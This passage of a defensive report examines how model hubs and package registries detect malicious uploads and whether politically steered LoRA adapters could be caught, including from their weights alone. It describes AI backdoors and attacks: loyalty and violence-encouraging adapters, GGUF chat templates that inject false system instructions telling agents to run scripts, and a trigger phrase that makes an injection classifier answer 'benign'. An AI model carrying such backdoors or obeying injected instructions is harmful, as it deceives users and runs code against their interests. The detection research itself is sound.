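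A hub can't estimate an adapter's audience from its download counts. A company may download an adapter once and serve it to a million customers, while an automated test that fetches the same file every night adds 365 downloads a year and reaches nobody. If someone merges the adapter into a full model and uploads the result, later downloads count towards the new page. The hub also can't tell from a download whether the eventual users can vote in a given election or ever discuss politics. To estimate reach, it would need to know which applications use the adapter and how many people use them, and the companies running those applications hold that information.

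### Harms that opinion studies miss

The number of people an adapter reaches is a poor guide to its harm if they make policy. The calculation above estimates almost no effect for an adapter with twenty users, but those users could work in a finance ministry. Fisher and colleagues note that policymakers already use AI for work such as legislative drafting, and their budget task comes closest to testing this risk. On a budget of $100 million, a shift of 5 percentage points redirects $5 million. The effect on actual budgets could be much smaller, because the participants were ordinary people with nothing at stake, while a real official has colleagues, rules and lobbyists that may push back against the adapter's influence.

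An adapter might also get people to act without changing their minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used AI conversations to ask 14,779 British adults to support various causes. The conversations raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The approaches that changed attitudes most did not gain the most signatures, and the effect on behaviour was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. An opinion survey could therefore miss an adapter that mobilises only one side's supporters.

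Steered text can also reach people who never use the chatbot. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), some of the 1,506 participants wrote posts with an assistant designed to express a fixed opinion of social media. The assistant changed both the opinions in their posts and their own views. Someone else may read such a post, summarise it or use it to train another model, with no sign that an adapter influenced it. Reading alone can persuade people. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a 200-word message from a model shifted readers' views by about 7 points without any conversation.

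Averages are least informative about rare, serious cases. The adapter that Lamerton and Roger built encourages violence only when the user already holds extreme views. It could leave the opinions of 100,000 people unchanged and still do great harm if one of them acted on its advice.

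## What do model hubs check today?

Model hubs mainly check whether a file could attack the computer that loads it. Hugging Face's documentation describes five scans of uploaded files, and none of them runs the model to check its output. An adapter trained to favour a politician would pass all five if its files contained only ordinary weights.

### Hugging Face's five scans

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, every upload or change to a repository triggers an antivirus scan. The scanner, ClamAV, is an open-source program that compares files with known malware. Cisco has announced that it will supply an updated version for every public file on the site. The scan covers only files under 2 GB, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). Most adapters are far smaller, but a merged model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 GB, so it would escape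 the scan unless the uploader split it into files under the limit.

A separate scan deals with pickle, a Python format that many people use to save model weights. A pickle file is a list of instructions that the computer follows in order to rebuild the saved object. Some instructions fetch a Python function by name, and another calls that function. A harmless file uses them to rebuild a matrix, but a malicious one can fetch a function that runs any code the attacker has stored in the file. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates a doctored file that runs the added code and then returns the original data intact, so a user might notice nothing wrong.

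ClamAV does not cover attacks that use pickle files, so Hugging Face runs a separate pickle scan. The scan reads a file's instructions without executing them, lists what the file would import, and highlights anything suspicious. Hugging Face warns that the method is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final decision to the user.

Two security companies add their own scans. JFrog's scanner analyses any code it finds in a model file, because such code is often legitimate (Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on JFrog). Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, detects attacks in pickle files and in the format of Keras, another machine-learning library (Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page on Guardian). JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that Hugging Face can mark a model "Dangerous" when JFrog's own product, Xray, does not, and vice versa.

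The remaining scan protects uploaders. A program called TruffleHog searches each upload for passwords and access keys left in by mistake, and Hugging Face emails the owner if a key still works (Hugging Face's *Secrets Scanning*).

### What happens when a scan flags a file

A badge beside each file shows whether it passed the antivirus scan. If any file fails, a message on the repository warns visitors, and Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file. A missing badge can mean that the file is still queued or that the scan itself failed. The documentation mentions no block on downloading, and Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* also describes only a notice. *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, calls the warning "a little tag" and argues that users have little or no protection.

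At least one adapter repository stayed public despite being labelled unsafe. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) found that test-lora-weights, a LoRA repository on Hugging Face, was still available on 5 May 2026. When Ali loaded its two pickle files in a controlled environment, they ran commands, read system files, collected environment variables (which often contain passwords) and connected to outside servers. The repository's name suggests that somebody may have been experimenting, but anyone who loaded the files the same way would have run the same code. Ali reported the repository to Hugging Face on 5 May and recommended its removal.

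Some flagged code is harmless, which is a reason to warn about it instead of blocking it. But a warning only helps people who see it. A developer whose script downloads an adapter by name may never open the page that shows the warning, and the people who later use the developer's chatbot won't see it either.

The scans also miss some attacks. In March 2026, a repository posing as a Qwen2 language model held only a 10.2-kilobyte pickle file in place of real weights. The file gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine. The repository had been up for three days and had 108 downloads when *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) reported it. Every scanner had either found no issue or not finished its scan.

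### Why safetensors does not solve the problem

Safetensors, a newer format for weights, avoids the danger of pickle because its files contain no instructions. Each file has a header listing the name, shape and position of each matrix, followed by the numbers. The loading program copies the numbers into memory and has nothing to execute. It also rejects any file in which the listed matrices don't exactly fill the space after the header, as Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, so an attacker can't add a program at the end.

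But the safetensors format doesn't limit how the stored values change the model's behaviour. A LoRA file holds the matrices B and A, and the loading program accepts any values in them. If one of xero91's published loyalty adapters and the control adapter xero91 trained without the loyalty were both saved as safetensors, both would load without running any code. Their headers could be identical, and only the values in the matrices would make the model favour a nation-state with one adapter and not the other.

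Safetensors doesn't remove every risk of malicious code, because a repository can include Python files alongside the weights. Some models need these files to work, and users allow them to run with a setting called trust_remote_code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examines this risk on five platforms, including Hugging Face, ModelScope and OpenCSG.

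GGUF is another common format, used mostly to run models on personal computers. Besides the weights, a GGUF file usually contains a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the text the model reads. The template can insert instructions that never appear in the chat window. Programs that load GGUF files also ignore anything after the last matrix, which leaves room to hide a file.

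### The Malspark scan

Attackers have used both weaknesses. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, who publishes through the security project Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, which had 2,428 downloads by the next day. Faisal (2026) adds in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files, with 2.56 petabytes of weights between them.

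A scanner can find hidden files by working out from the header where the last matrix ends and comparing that with the length of the file. For example, if the matrices end at 5,000 MB and the file is 5,011.47 MB long, the model has no use for the extra 11.47 MB. That is the size of the Windows program that Düzgün found in two of the repositories.

Düzgün looked for malicious templates by examining their text, without running any model. The scan covered 572,184 templates, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026).

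| Account | Repositories | Downloads by 27 November | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mir2k | 2 | 1,946 | A hidden Windows program, plus a template that makes the model print a command to unpack it |
| timdedid | 3 | 482 | A template that tells AI agents to download and run a script |

Mir2k's program could steal passwords, record the screen and mine cryptocurrency, but it did nothing until a user ran the printed command. The account uploaded the two models with clean templates on 22 and 24 November and added the command on 26 November, so an earlier check of the templates would have found nothing wrong. In timdedid's models, the words "What is" in a user's message made the template insert a false system instruction. The attack worked only if the model obeyed the instruction and the user had given an agent permission to run commands.

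Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag these files. Hugging Face disabled all five repositories after Düzgün published the findings, and by 28 November the download count had reached 2,807, according to Faisal. The number of victims is unknown, because a download does not show that anyone ran the command.

Five repositories out of 3.27 million is about one in 650,000. That rate is encouraging for these two methods, but it doesn't show how many adapters have a political loyalty. The scan checked only where the weights ended, without questioning any model or examining what the weights would make it write. Düzgün also released a tool, gguf-radar, that rebuilds a clean copy of an infected GGUF file without changing its weights, so if someone had first merged Lamerton and Roger's adapter into the model, the clean copy would still have the loyalty.

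A scan of templates could catch political steering that doesn't involve training. An uploader might write an instruction to favour the governing party into the template, where anyone could read it. Hugging Face could search every template for the names of parties and politicians, and Düzgün's scan suggests that this is practical. Adapter repositories that include a template would need the same check, since models in safetensors format can carry one in a separate file. The search would miss a preference that an attacker had trained into the weights.

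### How copied names attract downloads

Impersonation can give an unknown upload a large audience. In May 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated an OpenAI release and copied its model card almost word for word. It was among the most popular repositories on Hugging Face and had more than 200,000 downloads before the site removed it, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). One of the repository's files installed a program that steals passwords and other data.

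The security firm Pluto Security found a larger group of imitations in October. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that seven accounts had published 31 malicious repositories posing as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. The most popular, MENXIANGYU/qwen2-tiny, contained no model. Its Python code installed a cryptocurrency miner on the servers of users who had turned on trust_remote_code. By 28 October it had 28,412 downloads, nearly nine tenths of the campaign's total.

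The Protect AI and JFrog scanners missed the threat because they were checking for known malware and dangerous file formats, and the attack was in ordinary Python code. Pluto Security discovered the first wave partly by luck, because the attacker had left backup files in a test account. Hugging Face removed the accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days. Hugging Face later blocked qwen2-tiny too, but a copy under another account was still available when Antipov's article came out.

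A covert political adapter could borrow a trusted name in the same way, and it would be harder to catch. Researchers could read the mining script to see what it did, but a steered adapter has no such script. Its users would also have no stolen passwords or overloaded servers to make them suspicious.

### Checks on other hubs

Civitai's developer documentation lists virus-scan and pickle-scan results for each file, so its basic checks resemble Hugging Face's. Neither check would detect a slant in an adapter's output. Civitai focuses on image generators, so political text is a smaller concern there, although an image adapter could still favour a politician in its pictures.

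ModelScope, a Chinese hub, also hosted accounts from the Qwen2 campaign and removed them after complaints. Its response in that case was similar to Hugging Face's.

Ollama, which distributes models for people to run on their own computers, was slower than Hugging Face to act on the Malspark findings. KIberblick found one of timdedid's models still available on Ollama on 29 November, with 173 downloads, after Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories. The file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, exactly matched one that Düzgün had published, so Ollama could have found this copy just by comparing hashes. A shared list of hashes would catch only exact copies of a steered adapter, because merging the adapter or changing a single weight produces a new hash.

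### Signals that could help find steering

Hubs already hold information that could help them decide which adapters to examine first:

| Signal | Possible use | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Account age and past names | Give new or recently renamed accounts a closer look | Many new users are harmless, and an attacker can wait |
| Copied names and model cards | Find uploads that pose as another organisation's work | Honest people also copy names and cards when they convert a model |
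| Claimed base model | Choose the right model for a comparison with and without the adapter | Uploaders often get it wrong |
| File changes after publication | Repeat a test when someone replaces the weights | Honest uploaders update their files too |

Account names are easy to change, so a hub should track the account itself. In November 2026, JFrog reported a password-stealing fake model on Hugging Face. Five hours after publishing it, the account changed its name and published another malicious model, which had no weights and drew no warning. The account's internal number stayed the same, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day.

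A mismatch between an adapter's claimed and actual base model would be a poor warning sign by itself. Aharon and colleagues found that careless mismatches are common, so a hub that treated every one as suspicious would mainly find bad record-keeping. The claimed base model is more useful for setting up a behavioural test, provided the hub first confirms that the claim is correct.

A check applies only to the version it examined. Someone could publish a harmless adapter, wait for people to rely on it, and then replace the weights, much as Mir2k replaced its templates. Files can also change between a check and the download that follows it. Zafran Security found that diffusers, a Hugging Face library for image generators, checked a repository's configuration and then fetched the files in a second request about 0.3 seconds later. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino,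 2026) reports that an attacker who changed the configuration in between could run unchecked code. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in May 2026. Users can also protect themselves against later changes by downloading the exact version they have tested.

All of these signals concern how someone published a file, and a careful attacker can avoid triggering any of them. For example, a two-year-old account could upload a political-loyalty adapter under an original name, give the correct base model and never change the file. The account's record would look the same as an honest uploader's. To tell the two apart, a hub would need evidence about the adapter's behaviour, such as a comparison of its answers to political questions with the base model's. Hugging Face's documented scans do not collect such evidence.

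## What does malware detection on PyPI and npm show?

Package registries usually remove malware within a day of someone reporting it, but their methods rely on features of code that a politically steered adapter doesn't have. Two of the best documented registries are PyPI, the Python Package Index, and npm, its JavaScript counterpart. Anyone can upload a package of code to them for other programmers to install and reuse.

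Users published more than 3.9 million files on PyPI in 2025 and started more than 130,000 projects, according to PyPI (2025). GitHub, which runs npm, reported in April 2026 that people publish over 30,000 packages on npm each day, and that hundreds of them contain malicious code.

### Why PyPI switched off its first scanner

PyPI introduced automatic malware checks in 2020 and disabled them two years later. Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022) investigated why in *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*, a preprint later published as *Bad Snakes*. They interviewed two people from PyPI's maintainer community and an academic researcher, then tested PyPI's checks and two other scanners. All three used static rules, which search code for suspicious patterns without running it. One rule flagged installation scripts that open a network connection.

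PyPI's malware checks scanned only the installation script. They flagged 58.9% of known malicious packages, but also 14.9% of randomly chosen packages and 33.2% of popular ones. When Vu and colleagues applied the same rules to every Python file, the checks caught 85.7% of the malware but also flagged 94.2% of the popular packages. Harmless software also opens connections and starts other programs, and popular packages contain more code that can match a rule. A Microsoft scanner raised 124,267 alerts on one harmless package.

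PyPI's administrators had almost no time for false alarms. They were willing to spend about 20 minutes a week on malware reports, at about a minute each, and were already removing about 20 malicious packages a week. They told Vu and colleagues that even a 0.01% false positive rate would be too high. At 20,000 releases a week, that rate would produce only two false alarms, so lack of time doesn't fully explain their limit. They also doubted that scanning was worth much effort, because many malicious packages have almost no real downloads and a skilled attacker could evade any scanner. These views come from very few people, so their general reluctance is more informative than the exact limits.

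### What newer detectors achieve

Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, replaced fixed rules with a machine-learning model that scores each package on several hundred features, such as how often the code calls functions that run commands and how random its text looks. The operator sets the score at which the model raises an alert. A lower threshold catches more malware but also flags more harmless packages.

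| Detector and test | Malicious packages flagged | Harmless packages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI's 2020 checks, installation script only | 58.9% | 14.9% (random packages) |
| GuardDog, a newer tool with static rules | 6.6% | 1% |
| Machine-learning model, benchmark packages | 95.6% | 1% |
| Machine-learning model, live PyPI uploads in late 2024 | 69.5% | 1% |
| Retrained model, live uploads in spring 2025 | 83.3% | about 1% |
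| Retrained model, stricter threshold | about 43% | about 0.1% |

The last two rows show that a registry must choose between catching more malware and raising fewer false alerts. Over 37 days in 2025, people uploaded 91,949 releases to PyPI. At the looser threshold, the model raised about 26 alerts a day, of which 21 were false. At the stricter one, it raised fewer than five a day, and slightly more than half were correct, but it caught only 43% of the known malware (calculated from the 2.48 malicious releases it found per day and the 216 known to be among the uploads). At a minute per alert, reviewing even the stricter threshold's alerts would take about 33 minutes a week, more than the administrators offered in 2022. The true detection rates may be lower, since nobody can count malware that every detector and researcher missed.

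The fall from 95.6% on benchmark packages to 69.5% on live uploads shows that testing a detector only on collected examples can overstate how well it works in practice. Retraining on live packages raised detection in the 2025 uploads from 71% to 83%.

Attackers can also disguise their code. Montaruli and colleagues rewrote the code of malicious packages without changing what it did, for instance by encoding a web address and decoding it when the program ran. Detection fell from 95% to 24%. Training the detection model on disguised packages brought detection back to 87%, but only against the kinds of disguise it had seen.

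### Metadata, sandboxes and language models

Registries can also check a package's name and the account that uploaded it. PyPI automatically flags new projects whose names look like typosquatting, which means imitating a popular package's name in the hope that someone mistypes it.

Account checks work less well when an attacker steals an established account. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials. A rule that warned of unfamiliar publishers would have passed all 21 malicious npm releases with an identified publisher, because each came from an account that had published the package before. In the March 2026 attack on axios, a widely used JavaScript library, the attacker changed the account's email address. A rule that also compared email addresses would have caught both malicious axios releases, but the attacker could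 have avoided it by not changing the address.

The registry can also install the package in a sandbox, an isolated computer, and watch what the code does. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), which introduces the detector PyGuard, found that 94.4% of malicious packages attacked during installation and 4.2% when a program first loaded them. A sandbox that only installed and loaded each package would therefore trigger nearly all of them, though some malware might detect the sandbox and stay inactive.

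PyPI's administrators considered a sandbox unrealistic because they had enough computing power but not enough engineers to keep one secure. The Open Source Security Foundation's package-analysis tool runs packages and records what they do. Vu and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it reports only raw observations, and users must write the rules for judging them.

Language models can read code and explain what it appears to do, which could help an administrator who has only a minute for each report. *CHASE* (2026) describes language-model agents that analyze PyPI packages this way. PyGuard, one example of closer analysis, takes an average of 34 seconds per package. One copy running continuously could just keep up with the roughly 2,500 PyPI releases a day that Montaruli and colleagues collected, while npm would need about 12 copies. Speed is therefore no longer much of an obstacle,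 but someone still has to deal with the alerts.

### Who reviews the alerts

Security companies and independent researchers outside PyPI do much of its malware detection. They scan the registry, sort through the false alarms and report what they find. Vu and colleagues describe this as a trade in which the researchers gain publicity and the maintainers get mostly correct reports. A researcher looking for a new discovery can tolerate a 15% false positive rate, at least for a while, but that rate would overwhelm PyPI.

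Administrators then confirm the reports, usually quickly. PyPI resolved over 90% of issues within 24 hours (PyPI, 2024), and more than 95% of those took less than a minute of work. In 2025, it processed more than 2,000 malware reports, 66% within four hours, 92% within a day, and the slowest in four days.

These times start when someone sends a report, so they don't include how long the malware was online before anyone noticed. *CHASE* cites a package that stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service. It stayed on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024 and had 37,100 downloads.

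In April 2026, GitHub said that a person confirmed each detection on npm before the company acted, because a false positive rate of even 1% would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day. In July it began scanning releases before publication instead of after (GitHub, *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata*, 2026). A new release now waits about five minutes, or 15 or more at busy times, before anyone can install it. The system publishes the release, holds it for manual review or blocks it, and the publisher of a blocked package may be able to appeal.

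OpenSourceMalware's *NPM Implements Pre-Publication Malware Scanning, But Will It Work?* welcomes the scanning but argues that people cannot review hundreds of detections a day within five minutes, so software must now be deciding what to block. That seems likely for outright blocks, but a package held for review could wait much longer than five minutes. The more serious complaint is that GitHub has published neither a detection rate nor a false positive rate, so outsiders cannot tell how well the scan works.

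### Quarantine and removal

Until 2024, the main response of PyPI's administrators to a malware report was to delete the whole project. Deletion was practically irreversible, so they had to be sure before they acted. In August 2024 they began using quarantine, which PyPI's *Project Quarantine* (2024) describes. A quarantined project disappears from the index that installers read, and its owner cannot change it. Owners and security researchers can still see its status. An administrator then restores or deletes the project.

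By the end of 2024, PyPI administrators had quarantined about 140 projects and restored only one. That project contained deliberately obscured code, which PyPI's rules forbid, and its owner fixed the problem. The low number of restorations reflects how well people judged reports that already looked credible, not how accurate a scanner is.

PyPI also planned to quarantine projects automatically, for example after reports from two approved researchers or one approved researcher and one ordinary user. This would help on nights and weekends, when PyPI's only full-time security employee is off duty. The work was still under way in 2026, according to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook.

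Malicious code in popular packages tends to be found quickly. The 41 malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro reconstructed stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours and, where the removal time is known, for at most 2.5 days. A user who refused to install releases less than a day old would have avoided 36 of them. But in 2018, malicious code that stole from Bitcoin wallets went unnoticed for nearly two months in event-stream, a JavaScript package with almost two million weekly downloads.

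Most malicious packages reach far fewer people. PyGuard found 219 that nobody had reported, and PyPI confirmed and removed all of them. Together they had about 39,500 downloads, an average of 180 each, and some of those downloads were probably automated copies.

Removing a malicious package from its source doesn't remove every copy. PyGuard found more than 4,500 malicious packages on mirrors, which are sites that duplicate a registry. *Beyond Takedown* (2026) studied malicious modules for the programming language Go whose source had disappeared from GitHub. At least 1,577 were still available through a proxy, a service that stores copies for later downloads.

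People who have already installed a package also need a warning. GitHub publishes the names of compromised packages in an advisory database, and its Dependabot tool notifies projects that use them. PyPI includes a project's quarantine status in the data it sends to installation programs, so they can warn users.

### The Shai-Hulud worm

In September 2025, npm was hit by Shai-Hulud, a worm, meaning malware that spreads by itself. When a developer installed an infected package, a script searched the computer for passwords and access keys and published them on GitHub. If the worm found an npm key, it added itself to the 20 most popular packages that the key gave it permission to change and published new versions of them, as Krebs on Security (2025) reported. The cycle repeated when other developers installed those versions.

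The first npm release infected by a self-replicating worm appeared on 14 September at 17:58 UTC, according to the security firm ReversingLabs, cited in Help Net Security's *Self-replicating worm hits 180+ npm packages in (largely) automated supply chain attack*. Outside companies raised the alarm. Socket and StepSecurity identified 40 infected packages, and another 147 soon followed, according to Eriksen in *S1ngularity/nx attackers strike again*. GitHub heard about the attack on the day it began. It removed more than 500 packages and blocked new uploads that contained known traces of the worm, according to its *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*.

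Blocking known traces did not stop later versions:

| Date | Event | Reported size |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Shai-Hulud 2.0 | 796 packages with over 20 million weekly downloads |
| May 2026 | Attack on the @antv packages | 639 malicious versions in one hour |
| August 2026 | ChainDrop | More than 400 or more than 1,300 packages, depending on the count |
| September 2026 | The May worm again | Four packages |

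The November figures come from Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025). Eriksen, of the security firm Aikido, recognised that wave from alerts less than an hour old (*Shai Hulud Launches Second Supply-Chain Attack*). According to Akamai, copies of the worm's source code appeared on GitHub in May, so other attackers no longer had to write their own. The lower count for ChainDrop comes from Muncaster's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026), and the higher one from TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*.

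The small September wave is the most revealing because it came after npm had started scanning releases before publication. All four packages contained the same malicious file that attackers had used in May, and its hash was publicly known, yet npm's scan did not block them. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Aikido noticed them. Comparing hashes is about the easiest check a registry can run, so the failure probably came from how npm had set up its scan rather than from technical difficulty.

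After the first wave, the security researcher Nicholas Weaver told Krebs on Security that registries should require a person's explicit consent for every release. In May 2026, npm introduced an optional version of this, in which a release waits in a queue until a maintainer approves it (GitHub, *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm*, 2026).

GitHub listed further changes in July. Important accounts now become read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the account's email address or uses a recovery code. npm version 12 no longer runs installation scripts unless the user approves them. Dependabot waits three days before suggesting a routine update, which gives researchers time to find any malware in it.

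Only the new scan is meant to detect malicious code. The other measures make it harder to publish from a stolen account, stop installation from running code automatically, or give other people time to find a problem. A model hub could use some of them, but they would do little against an uploader who publishes a steered adapter from their own account and approves its release.

### What carries over to adapters

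Model hubs could adopt checks for impersonation almost unchanged. A hub can compare repository names as easily as PyPI can compare package names, and this check could have flagged PoisonGPT's misspelled account name. The hub would also avoid any argument about politics, because it would be acting against a false identity.

New accounts and sudden bursts of uploads are useful warning signs on both package registries and model hubs. An account that publishes 639 versions in an hour deserves attention whatever the files contain. A hub could use the same signal to catch someone who uploads hundreds of steered adapters in the hope that a few become popular. But looking for bursts would miss someone who uploads a single political adapter, which can be enough to influence users. A worm has to publish quickly because defenders will soon stop it, but this uploader has no need to hurry because nobody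 is looking for the adapter.

Quarantine would suit a model hub well. The hub could hide a suspicious adapter from download tools while somebody tests it, and restore it if the suspicion proves wrong. A mistaken quarantine would harm an honest uploader less than a mistaken deletion, so the hub could act on weaker evidence. However, if someone had already merged a steered adapter into another model, the merged copy would stay online, much as malicious packages survive on mirrors.

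A company can also use a more sensitive test than a registry can, because it has fewer packages to check. When Montaruli and colleagues monitored only the 1,596 packages that one large company used, they allowed a false positive rate of 10% and got only 1.24 false alarms a day. Similarly, a business that uses three adapters could spend a day testing each one with questions, which no hub could do for every upload.

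### Where the comparison fails

An administrator can read the source code of most packages. If a report identifies a line that sends saved passwords to an unknown server, the administrator may be able to confirm it in a minute. An adapter has no such line, so a convincing report would need a set of political questions, answers with and without the adapter, and enough repetitions to rule out chance. The hub would then have to run the model again to check the results. Each report would take far longer than a minute, so a team of PyPI's size could handle far fewer.

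Malware also has to act in ways that a sandbox can record, such as opening a network connection or reading a password file. Analysts can spot these actions without knowing what the attacker wants. Installing a package is enough to trigger most malware, but a steered adapter shows its slant only when someone asks about a subject it was trained to slant.

Adapters are safer to test than packages. PyPI's administrators rejected sandboxes partly because running unknown packages is dangerous, but a hub could safely load a safetensors adapter into a trusted copy of the base model and ask it questions, as long as the model had no access to tools. The hard part would be choosing the questions and judging the answers.

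People mostly agree that stealing passwords is malicious, though some cases on package registries are disputed. *MalGuard* (2025) scanned 64,348 PyPI packages and flagged 144, of which reviewers confirmed 113 as malicious. The other 31 were 25 test demos and six pranks, including one that displayed messages about "Crazy Thursday". The MalGuard team reported the pranks to PyPI anyway. With political steering, even the main cases are disputed. Two careful reviewers could read the same answer about a border and disagree about whether it is slanted. Automatically quarantining an adapter after two reports would also be risky, because its political opponents could file them.

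Disclosure could reduce this problem. npm now requires publishers of legitimate packages that resemble malware, such as security testing tools, to declare them and include a file explaining their purpose. A similar rule would be useful for adapters, even though, as OpenSourceMalware objects, no attacker will make such a declaration. A hub could require uploaders to state any political slant, then act on a clear, undeclared one without deciding whether it was fair. The hub would still need to detect the slant, and reviewers could still disagree about small ones.

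Malware researchers can also train detectors on thousands of real attacks. The benchmark that Montaruli and colleagues used contains 3,190 malicious packages, and they improved their model with malware from live uploads. Nobody has a comparable collection of covert political adapters, because the known examples come from researchers. A detector trained on those examples might do very well in laboratory tests but then drop by more than the 26 percentage points that the malware model lost on live uploads.

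Finally, malware's victims want it removed, and companies earn money by finding it. Users of a steered adapter may never notice anything wrong, and few customers would pay for a political audit of someone else's model. A one-day waiting period would have kept out most of the malicious releases that Santos-Grueiro studied, because other people discovered them within hours. The same delay for new adapters would achieve little unless the hub, or someone with a reason to pay for it, tested them during that day.

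## Can steering be found in an adapter's weights without running it?

Detectors that examine only an adapter's weights can find simple backdoors in adapters made in the lab, sometimes with no errors. No published study has tested any of the detectors described below on a political slant spread through ordinary answers. Their results also depend heavily on the base model and on the attacks they were trained to catch.

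A working method would benefit a hub greatly, because the weights contain the trained behaviour whether or not anyone triggers it, while someone who questions a model has to guess what to ask. Checking weights can also be very fast. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) computed one statistic for an adapter of a small model in under a second on one processor core. At one second each, the 225,716 adapters in Hugging Face's derivatives table would take about 63 hours, not counting downloads.

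### Reducing an adapter to twenty numbers

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that uses the shape of an adapter's changes to four matrices in one layer of the model. These matrices are the query, key, value and output projections of attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a text.

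The adapter adds a product BA to each matrix it modifies. BA maps certain patterns in its input to matching patterns in its output, and each singular value measures the strength of one such pairing. At rank 16, BA has at most 16 nonzero singular values, even if the matrix has millions of entries.

The detector therefore avoids working with the full matrix for most of its calculations. It first splits each thin matrix into two factors, a step called QR decomposition:

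B = Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂R₂

The columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular and have length one, so these matrices turn vectors without stretching them. All the stretching happens in R₁ and R₂, which have only r rows and r columns. Putting the factors back together gives

BA = Q₁(R₁R₂ᵀ)Q₂ᵀ

The core matrix R₁R₂ᵀ has the same non-zero singular values as BA, but at rank 16 it contains only 256 numbers. The singular values stay the same if an uploader replaces B and A with a different pair that has the same product.

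The detector then computes five statistics. Two measure the size of the change: the largest singular value, σ₁, and the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. Another two measure how evenly the change is spread. Concentration is the largest singular value's share of the total:

E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ)

Entropy uses every singular value's share, πⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ):

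H = −Σ πⱼ ln πⱼ

A matrix with singular values 8, 1 and 1 has shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, since the values add up to 10. The concentration is 0.80, and the entropy is 0.8 × 0.223 + 2 × 0.1 × 2.303, or 0.64. With three equal values, each share is one third, so the concentration falls to 0.33 and the entropy rises to ln 3, or 1.10. High concentration and low entropy mean that a single pairing accounts for most of the change.

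The fifth statistic, kurtosis, is high when a few entries of BA are much larger than the rest. Computing it requires the full product, because the singular values don't determine the sizes of individual entries.

Five statistics for each of four matrices make 20 numbers per adapter. Puertolas Merenciano's team put these numbers on a common scale and trained a logistic regression on them. The regression multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. The detector flags an adapter whose score reaches a set threshold.

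### What the 100% result covers

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues trained a separate detector for each of three base models, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Gemma 2 2B. Each detector learned from 400 harmless adapters and 100 backdoored ones, then correctly classified all 50 new adapters of each kind. With only 50 harmless adapters in each test, the true false positive rate could still be almost 6% at 95% confidence, which would mean flagging many harmless adapters on a large hub.

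The backdoors were also very simple. The trigger was either the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:", and the output was a fixed word, "HACKED". Poisoned examples made up 1%, 3% or 5% of the training data. The test adapters used the same two triggers and the same range of poisoning rates as the adapters used to train the detector, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar attack.

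The adapters were also unusual in changing only the attention matrices in layer 21, whereas most of those in Kliukovkin's census changed all seven main matrices in each block. On a combined measure that runs from 0 to 1, backdoored and harmless adapters differed by 0.79 when training changed layer 21, but by only 0.07 when it changed layer 9.

A score also doesn't show what the adapter does. To find out, the researchers took the strongest output pattern in one of Llama's matrices and listed the 20 words in the model's vocabulary that matched it best. When 5% of the training examples were poisoned, the highest-ranked form of "hack" was about fifth on average. At 1%, the word was almost always missing from the list, though the detector still caught every backdoored adapter. A hub could therefore flag adapters accurately without being able to explain why to the uploader, which would be a particular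 problem if it wanted to remove an adapter for its politics.

Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the detector. They suggest that such an attacker could spread the change over more matrices or more singular values, though this might make the backdoor less reliable.

### Why another statistic failed on a larger model

Lelle trained adapters to recognise prompt injections, which are attempts to insert unauthorised instructions into a model's input. The backdoored versions labelled an injection "benign" if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a phrase worded like a citation of an internet standard.

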